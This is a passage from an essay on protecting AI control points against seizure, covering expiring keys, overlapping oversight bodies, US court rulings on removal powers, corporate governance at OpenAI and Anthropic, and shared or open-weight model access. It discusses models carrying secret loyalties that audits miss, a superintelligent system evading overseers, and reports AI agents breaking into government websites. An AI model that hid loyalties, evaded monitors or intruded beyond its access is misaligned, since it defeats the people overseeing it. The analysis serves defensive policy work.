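A key should belong to an office, so that it stops working when its holder leaves. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January, and the president's key could expire at the same moment. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would then have no valid key. But the power to issue the next key would become a control point, since whoever held it could withhold the key from the winner. Several bodies should share that power, and the machines need clocks that no single administrator can reset.

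Keys that expire sooner are less useful to a thief. If a commander's key lasts a week, a stolen copy stops working within seven days unless the thief can renew it. But renewal requires a working government, so an enemy that prevented renewal for a week would disarm the country. Keys for air defence could last much longer than keys for domestic deployments, because air defence is less useful in a coup and more urgent in a war.

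A delay before new authority takes full effect gives other people time to object. The Soviet coup collapsed within about three days, so a 72-hour delay would have kept Yanaev from commanding automated forces until the coup was over. The delay would not have stopped Yoon, who had been president for more than two years. After a genuine assassination, the same delay would limit the lawful successor to defending the country for the first three days. A legislature that can still meet could shorten the delay by confirming the successor.

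### Estonia's copy in Luxembourg

A government can also keep reserve copies of its systems in an allied state. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, stores backups in a government data centre in Luxembourg, which it calls a data embassy. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets for the site, including court files, treasury records and the land and population registries. If an occupier in Tallinn altered the land registry, the Estonian government could later restore it from the copy. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021.

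The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without approval from Estonia's authorised representative, except in emergencies such as a fire. Either country must give 24 months' notice to end the treaty. After the treaty ends, Luxembourg may give the archives only to the authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the archives as it would its own until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

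That clause is a small precedent for handling disputed authority, because under it the host keeps the data safe and waits. It also leaves Luxembourg to judge who lawfully represents Estonia. The treaty lets Estonia name its representative through diplomatic channels, so a usurper who seized the foreign ministry could send Luxembourg a new name, and Luxembourg would have to choose between the ministry and a government in exile.

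Reserve copies of a government's AI systems would raise the stakes, because a captor who obtained them could use them. The host would also have physical possession of the copies, with only a treaty promise to protect them. Estonia could encrypt such copies and divide the key among several representatives in different countries, none of whom the foreign ministry could replace on its own, so that a letter from a captured ministry would not be enough to release the copies.

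## Oversight bodies that overlap

No matter who shares control of a government's or company's AI, somebody has to check how they use it. Someone who seizes control and disables that oversight may have months to act unobserved. If there is only one inspector, a single dismissal, bribe or false report could be enough. Several bodies with overlapping duties are much harder to disable, unless one person can shut them all down together.

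### Landau's case for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau disagrees with the view, often held by reformers, that having two agencies do the same job is wasteful. The article begins with his plane making an emergency landing after something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft. Landau calls an airliner "a very redundant system" and thinks government should be more like one.

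Landau relies on the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like Moore and Shannon, studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose an inspector misses one abuse in ten. Two independent inspectors would both miss it one time in 100, and three would all miss it one time in 1,000. Each extra inspector adds the same cost but divides the remaining risk by ten. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post that applies Landau's ideas to military purchasing, gives the example of a 100-step process with no backups, which works only 36.6% of the time even though each step works 99% of the time.

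Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. In the blog's own example, the Pentagon was paying one supplier an average of over $400 million per rocket launch, and learned that this was too much when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, if two inspectors examine the same AI model and disagree, at least one must be wrong, which gives somebody a reason to investigate.

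Landau criticized the emphasis on efficiency for years. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, he and Chisholm call efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration.

### Why more guards may give less security

Inspectors, unlike rudders, know about one another and may behave differently as a result. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) objects that earlier work took each agency's behaviour as given. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work, and their goals may differ from those of the politician who set them up.

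After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that this could backfire. An added guard may be working for the attackers, or may share a weakness with the others. Guards may also leave the work to one another, and the people running a site may take more risks because they feel safer. AI oversight could fail in the same ways. An extra auditor could leak the weights, three regulators might each assume that another had read the safety report, and a developer might release a riskier model because it expected someone else to catch any problems.

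Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another but shows that the result depends heavily on the details. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn uses multiplication instead of subtraction, so each added guard makes everyone 15% or 5% less effective. In another of his models, guards improve as the force grows. A lone guard is only 10% effective, and each added guard, up to the tenth, makes everyone 20% more effective. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

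| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time | Gain 20% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's version, adding a sixth guard badly harms security, while under the mildest assumption, guards after the fourth are just unnecessary. Bunn knew of no public data to show which assumption is closest to the truth. He doubted Sagan's version because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think those guards are useless.

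He argues that adding guards could improve security because outnumbered guards expect to lose. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack, and expected their colleagues to run too. A larger force might stand and fight. It could also keep two people on every critical task, and one traitor would do it less harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to inspectors. An official who alone accuses a head of government can expect to be dismissed and to achieve little, but may speak up if two other bodies are likely to confirm the accusation.

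Bunn recommends learning from mock attacks, which nuclear sites already stage. In an AI version, several auditors would examine a model with a planted secret loyalty, without comparing notes. If they all missed the loyalty for the same reason, adding another auditor of the same kind would achieve little.

### Questions to ask of every overseer

Two bodies with different names and separate offices may still depend on the same person. Five questions help to reveal this.

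| Question | How a captor could exploit a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | Fill it with friends |
| Who can remove them? | Dismiss anyone who objects |
| Who pays for it? | Cut its budget until it stops working |
| Who informs it? | Show it false or incomplete records |
| Can it act when another body is captured? | Capture the body it has to wait for |

Oversight bodies are vulnerable to a common-cause failure if they all depend on the same person for the same thing. That person can defeat them all, no matter how many there are.

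Removing an overseer can block an action or make it easier, depending on what the rules allow when the overseer is missing. If a developer needs an inspector's signature to release a model, dismissing the inspector stops the release. But if the developer may release the model unless an inspector objects, dismissing the inspector removes the obstacle. Someone who seized control of the developer and wanted to release a model would therefore dismiss only the second kind of inspector.

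### Seventeen inspectors general

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and other misconduct inside American government agencies. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 of them. Each received the same two-sentence email, with "changing priorities" given as the reason. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, he dismissed the inspectors general of all but two cabinet agencies.

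The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that the head of each agency carried out the dismissal by cutting off the inspector's access to the agency's devices, networks and buildings. Between March and May, the president nominated replacements for four of the eight.

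In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reason, that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm". Even if she had reinstated them, the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Reyes postponed other questions until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in July 2026.

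The 17 inspectors worked in different buildings on different subjects, so it would have been hard to bribe or deceive them all. But the president could remove all of them, and did so in a single day. He ignored the notice rule, which was meant to give Congress a month to react, and lost nothing by doing so.

A rule like this would be harder to ignore if the inspector's access did not depend on the agency. Suppose the legislature issued an AI inspector's badge and login, and both kept working until 30 days after the legislature received notice of a dismissal. A president could still announce the dismissal, but the inspector would have a month to copy evidence and brief lawmakers. It is doubtful that American courts would allow such a law after what the Supreme Court decided in June 2026.

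### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

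On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They reasoned that because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, that person must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The test is whether an agency exercises executive power, for instance by writing binding rules for private companies, judging cases against them or taking them to court, all of which an AI regulator would want to do.

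The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the bank's governors, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this ruling as narrow. The Court found that the administration had not let the governor it was trying to fire argue her case. A new AI regulator would have no comparable history to rely on.

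The Court raises a serious objection to divided oversight when it quotes Alexander Hamilton, who wrote that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In the 1940s, the British scholar Herman Finer likewise considered clear lines of command the basis of democratic responsibility, as *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* explains. If five bodies oversee an AI company and all miss a disaster, voters will struggle to know whom to blame. But a single line of command helps voters only while they can still remove the person at the top, and if that person is the one seizing power, every overseer below works for them.

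The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could still limit presidential influence. Congress could require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party has three. The president cannot make it act against a rival company without the vote of a member of the other party. But the president could dismiss both of those members, leaving the commission without the four votes it would need to investigate the president's friends.

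Congress also has its own inspector, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. In 1986, however, the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A federal AI overseer with the power to enforce rules will therefore probably answer to the president, while one that answers to Congress can investigate and publish but not enforce. It would make sense to have both kinds, so that a president who stopped enforcement could not also stop the public from hearing about it.

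Lower courts are working out how far the ruling extends. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the law protecting ordinary civil servants usurps presidential power. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) quotes his warning that accepting the argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. If other courts agree, an AI agency's engineers may be harder to dismiss than its leaders. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that an appeals court considered the removal of members of two more boards in November.

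### Overseers beyond the president's reach

Some public bodies that can investigate American AI developers do not depend on the president.

| Overseer | Who can remove its leaders | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | The president | Investigate and sue over deceptive or unfair conduct |
| Justice Department and FBI | The president | Investigate and prosecute crimes |
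| California's attorney general | The state's voters, or its legislature by impeachment | Enforce the state's 2025 law on frontier AI |
| The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Demand documents, test models and seek fines |

California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, a power that somebody could misuse.

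The pairing has some of the redundancy Landau wanted. Californian voters and European governments have different interests, and nobody can dismiss both the attorney general and the staff in Brussels. If one stopped work under pressure, the other could continue. But Congress can override state AI laws, and a developer could avoid much of the law in the EU by not selling there.

European regulators and state attorneys general would be little help if a president moved the most powerful models into a secret military project. European AI law exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and a state attorney general has no right to inspect classified federal work. Oversight would fall to congressional committees and the courts, which would rely heavily on what the executive told them.

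### Audits that go to the company's board

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to Görgen (2026), in the critical column *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said would be the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

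This arrangement does badly on most of the questions above. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what to show it. The board could act on a bad report, but at some companies the board depends on the person it would have to restrain. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can elect its whole board. An auditor might still deter less powerful executives, and an honest board would learn things it now misses.

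The same column contains good evidence for having outsiders look as well. In mid-2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by Transluce, an independent research laboratory. Another OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's public health system in June. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI's board would have been a poor substitute for an overseer with a separate source of information.

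Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying who would be on it or what it could do. He said the Justice Department and the FBI, whose heads he can dismiss, would handle regulatory issues.

### OpenAI's two boards

A board's formal powers may give it little control in practice, as events at OpenAI showed in November 2023. The board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, the largest investor, which offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

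OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without anyone's permission, and investors could not remove its members. But it depended on Altman for information and on the staff to keep working. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, so the staff who pressed for his return may have been correcting a bad decision. Either way, a board whose only serious power is dismissal will hesitate to use it, and its members may lose their seats if they try.

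In October 2025, OpenAI restructured. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of a new for-profit company, along with the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions before letting this proceed:

- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits.
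- The chair of the safety committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive notice of major changes to the company's governance.

At first, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost all the same members, so the Foundation was a weak check on the company. Anyone who won over the company's directors would also have won over most of the Foundation's. Two members who don't sit on both boards cannot outvote the others, but they can see the company's information and warn the attorneys general, who are elected. This gives the conditions more force than the company's own rules would have.

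The power to halt a release also does not cover a model that is never released. An executive who wanted exclusive access would keep the best model inside the company, so a safety committee would need authority over internal use to prevent that.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave an outside group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors after consulting it.

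This makes it hard for a chief executive to fill the board with friends. But the trustees act slowly, because they must replace directors, who must then agree to dismiss the chief executive. A plot that took a week would probably be over before the trustees had chosen new directors. They also depend on the company for most of what they know, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without their consent.

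Selling shares to the public affects the Trust in conflicting ways. If the special shares keep their rights, thousands of small shareholders are harder to organise against the trustees than a few founders and early investors. But funds that buy large blocks of shares may want a board that puts profit first. A listed company must also disclose important risks, and Görgen notes that Anthropic's listing prospectus devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to them. The trustees, investors and journalists can all read such disclosures, so the chief executive cannot easily withhold the information from only some of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the disclosure rules, although since *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss its members.

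The Trust and OpenAI's Foundation both restrain a chief executive better than they restrain a government, because a president can threaten directors with prosecution instead of having to win a vote.

### A review body for government contracts

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, drafted by a former Google DeepMind employee, is designed to protect an overseer from being quietly removed. It would create a seven-person body inside an AI company to review contracts with the military, police and intelligence services. Its members would look for weapons that select and attack targets without proper human control, and for AI profiling of people who are not already under investigation.

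| Question | The proposal's answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The company's chief scientist: at least four from AI research, two from government sales or deployment, one outside expert |
| Who can remove them? | The chief scientist, with a written explanation to the whole body |
| Who pays? | The company, which must give 30 days' notice before cutting the budget |
| Who informs them? | The company gives them full contracts, and employees can report problems anonymously |
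| What can they do? | Publish a yearly count of overruled findings to the company's AI employees |

The body normally has ten working days to examine a risky contract, and can take ten more. It cannot block the contract. If it finds a violation, the chief scientist or chief executive may go ahead anyway but must explain why in writing. If at least six of the seven members still object, the matter goes to the company's board. Five are enough when the violation concerns weapons.

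One person appoints and removes every member, so the body is not independent by the usual tests. The proposal relies on making interference visible. The company may abolish the body, but it must first warn all its AI employees and tell them about every unresolved violation. Members who resign over how the company handled their findings can say so. Employees can ask whether the company overruled a finding on their own project, and may then refuse to work on it. An executive would have reason to take this seriously after November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over the firing of Sam Altman.

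If the oversight body falls below four members, new high-risk contracts have to wait, so a chief scientist who dismissed everyone to speed up those contracts would delay them instead. The body's one real veto is over removing the monitoring or the means of suspending a customer, so a government could not quietly arrange to go unmonitored.

This arrangement has three weaknesses. The company's lawyers attend every discussion to keep the records privileged, so courts and outside investigators cannot see them unless the company releases them. Some members would need security clearances, and the government decides who gets them. The warnings reach only employees, who would have less influence once AI could do their jobs.

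### When nobody understands the system

Even overseers that pass all the tests could fail together if none of them can tell what the AI is doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways, and that familiar checks stop being independent when that assumption no longer holds.

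When one check on an institution is weak, the others normally still work. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, for example, but legislators can still question its leaders, judge whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge.

Rost then imagines a single superintelligent system with limited authority over some part of government, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. If humans can't understand its reasoning, publishing that reasoning doesn't help, and neither does questioning the system, because they can't evaluate its answers. They can threaten to replace it, but they don't know when they should, and it may be able to evade them. Transparency, questioning and punishment all fail without the ability to judge the system's performance.

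The example is hypothetical, and Rost acknowledges that several such systems checking one another might do better. The problem may also be partly technical, since better tools for reading an AI's internal workings could make its reasoning easier to follow. But Rost expects the same pattern wherever an AI's abilities grow faster than the tools for understanding it.

A human captor could create this situation on purpose. Suppose a chief executive has exclusive access to a model that can hide a secret loyalty from every available test. The board, California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office could each inspect the company with their own staff and money, and all approve it. Outside auditors who use AI would be in a similar position if they all rented the same model.

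This suggests a sixth question, which is how each overseer would know that something was wrong. Two auditors who use different tools are more useful than five who share one. Overseers should also have some checks that require very little understanding. A meter can count how much computing a company uses without anyone understanding the model, and anybody can see that a licence has expired. Rost's history includes an example from ancient Rome, where the Senate could give a dictator sweeping powers in an emergency, but for no more than six months, and any citizen could count the months. Rost adds that the limit worked because Romans could also shame or punish a dictator who stayed, so a deadline still needs somebody able to enforce it.

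### What overlap costs

Every additional inspector takes up the company's time. If an audit occupies ten engineers for six weeks, five audits use 300 weeks of engineering, about a year's work for six people. A company with thousands of engineers could easily spare them, but a start-up might not be able to. The auditors could save effort by sharing one set of records, but then whoever prepared the records could deceive them all, as the thieves did to Bybit's signers. It would be safer for each auditor to collect data directly from the company's machines and share only routine work, such as checking staff lists.

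Overseers also make mistakes. Suppose five bodies can each stop a release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. A safe release then has a 23% chance of being delayed. Letting any body impose a two-week pause, but requiring two to extend it, would limit how long these delays last.

Overlapping oversight bodies may issue conflicting orders. In May 2025, a judge in an American copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, while European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. Someone who had seized a control point could exploit such conflicts by choosing which order to obey. For serious cases, the overseers should agree in advance which order has priority, and it would often be sensible to put preserving evidence first.

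Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of five bodies has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Inspectors can lower this risk by examining weights and code at the company and taking no copies. They do need to keep their own record of each inspection, because a company that holds the only record can alter it.

Finally, a company may be able to choose its own regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it instead of the regulator for national banks. The new regulator had a reputation for being more lenient and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

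American banking had many regulators, but banks could switch between them, so one lenient agency was enough to weaken the whole system. Landau's inspectors, by contrast, would all examine the same bank. AI developers can similarly move their headquarters or register in another state, and staying in California was one of the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025. States could reduce the incentive to move by basing their rules on where a company sells or uses its models, so that moving would not free it from any overseer.

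## Sharing access so that no captor gains a lead

An overseer with weaker AI than the company it inspects may miss whatever the company is hiding. That gap also makes the company worth seizing, because a captor gains most from AI that nobody else can match. If rivals, auditors and other branches of government already have comparable systems, capturing one model or company gives little advantage. Sharing access therefore reduces V, the value of what the captor would seize.

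### Four things to share

| What others receive | Can a captor take it back? | What the captor can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which models exist and who uses them for what | No, but it soon goes out of date | The whole lead, though not in secret |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes, by closing accounts | The whole lead, after closing them |
| Computing power of their own | Only by seizing the data centre or cutting off its supplies | Sole use of any better model |
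| A copy of the weights | No | Newer models and a larger stock of chips |

Knowledge is the easiest thing to share. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use, and how much computing power goes to each purpose. The public would see a redacted version, while officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors would see more. Disclosure doesn't shrink a lead, but it lets legislators know which models exist so that they can ask for access.

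### Different recipients for different capabilities

Making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but some capabilities are dangerous when many people have them. The risk of a coup is greatest when only one person or group has a capability, while the risk from terrorists and foreign enemies grows as more people get it. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for four kinds of capability.

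| Capability | Who should have it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Very few, overseen by both the executive and the legislature | Private companies do no research that could enable a coup without government supervision |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military, then others | Several parties watch the defenders, who might exploit a flaw instead of fixing it |
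| AI research | Employees in several teams, auditors and government testing institutes | No team or group of executives has much better models or much more computing than the others |
| Strategy | The public if possible, otherwise company boards and staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Outsiders get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives |

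Company executives and post-training staff should not be among the early cyber defenders, because they are best placed to plant a secret loyalty. Strategic advice is different because a president's opponents can use it too, for example to work out what the president is planning. Forethought's main exception to sharing access is superhuman persuasion, which could be destabilising if everyone had it. If a developer will not share a capability, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to at least see records of how people use it.

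One general-purpose model may have all four kinds of capability. To share some and withhold others, a developer has to train the model to refuse certain requests or block them as they arrive, and give selected users a version without those limits.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports the company's claim that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The partners and these organisations would use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers had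 anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic was not yet ready to release its own model generally because, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards.

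Critics still saw this as exclusive access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are beginning to decide who can work at the frontier. The software developer Armin Ronacher argues that Anthropic has every financial incentive to restrict what people do with its models and presents the restrictions as safety measures, although some of them may be defensible.

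Part of this charge seems right. Anthropic chose who could defend themselves first, and its launch partners were mostly large American companies. A bank that uses Mythos to check its own software also learns nothing about what Anthropic does with the model. But keeping Mythos inside the company would have been more exclusive, and releasing it to everyone would have given it to attackers before defenders were ready. Giving it to defenders first is roughly what Forethought had recommended a year earlier.

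Anthropic has since developed safeguards and released a public version, Claude Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with the unrestricted cyber and biology abilities open only to vetted organisations. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the public may lose little outside the restricted areas. This makes it harder to argue that the original restriction was mainly commercial. Settling whether each remaining restriction is necessary would still take a reviewer with no stake in the company's sales.

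A different weakness emerged in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and to Fable 5. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview, while the order left the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, without access. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. ENISA got it in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026). *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that Brussels had been negotiating for access.

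That order showed how quickly a government can withdraw shared access. A captor with the same authority could cut off everyone else and keep the model. Sharing a model through one company's servers therefore lowers the payoff of seizure only while someone other than the captor controls access.

### How far ahead the leaders are

If the captor cuts everyone off, the others must fall back on the next-best AI they can get. For some, this would be a rival company's model. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. Anyone without access to those companies' models could still use open-weight models, whose weights they can download.

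Several organisations measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and the research group Epoch AI, which collects its findings in *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General, for one Chinese model | About 8 months |
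| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public, but by 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows the same problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models at cyber tasks, even though it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. Someone who seized a leading developer that month would still have gained an advantage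 in hacking.

These comparisons also leave out models that a developer has finished but not released. If open-weight models appear to be six months behind, but a company uses its new model internally for two months before releasing it, a captor inside the company has an eight-month lead over them.

### When a few months become years

Epoch AI compares the four-month gap it found in May to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of that size seems too small to let anyone overpower a state. But Cotra explains that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same four-month gap would become a much larger gap in ability.

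Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and AI then makes research ten times faster at both. The follower is still four months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in those four months as it used to make in 40. If only the leader has AI good enough to speed up its research, the gap keeps growing. After six months, the leader has made 60 months of progress, measured at the old speed, and the follower has made six, so the four-month gap has become 58 months.

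The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Experiments still need chips and time, and Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes. But she thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Police and armies might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the same AI.

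AI research is the most urgent capability to share. If AI speeds up research tenfold, an auditor who gets the newest research model one month late is ten months behind in the ability to detect a secret loyalty.

Cotra would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone, with a third party checking that they comply. A strict version of this rule would have forced Anthropic in April 2026 either to sell Mythos without adequate safeguards or to stop using it. A narrower rule could give selected outsiders access to a new model on the same day the company's own staff get it. *Model access for third parties* lists possible recipients, including the research laboratory Transluce, the EU's AI Office and the British and American testing institutes. These recipients would need enough computing power to use the model seriously, since a few hundred questions a day would be little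 help against a company running a million copies.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only way to share the model itself without a captor being able to undo it. Stealing the model becomes pointless because anyone can download it. No government order can take it away from people who already have it. ENISA could have run an open-weight model on its own computers throughout the summer of 2026. Researchers can also inspect the weights for hidden behaviour without the developer's permission.

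A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the model's refusals. Nobody can log or block what those users do. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that cyber defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

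In a recent example from Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was possible because software companies often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal the flaw. Open weights thus lower the payoff of seizing a developer but also make it cheaper to attack other control points. A developer could reduce this danger by letting defenders use a model before publishing its weights, although a delay would not help much against biological weapons, which nobody can patch against.

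Equal access to weights also leaves power unequal, because some actors have far more chips to run the model on. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, one copy takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the 2025 price of $31,000 per chip, those cost over half a million dollars. A university or city government could afford this, but a captor with 100,000 chips could do thousands of times as much work with the same model. Forethought therefore wants stricter rules on use wherever a few people control most of the computing power, even if many have access to the model.

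Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with the resources to compete with the companies. The commons would do most to limit a captor's lead if it had its own data centres in places that neither the leading companies nor their home government controlled. It could also train new models. Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies that could stop publishing at any time, and without new releases, the models people had already downloaded would fall further behind every month.

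### One national project or several

Some people would rather concentrate AI development than spread it. They propose merging the leading Western developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines three effects such a merger could have.

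A single Western AI project would have no Western competitor to race against, so it could spend longer on safety. By pooling chips, it might also gain a longer lead over China and use the extra time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response. Regulation could also slow a race between several Western companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies scrutinise one another's systems.

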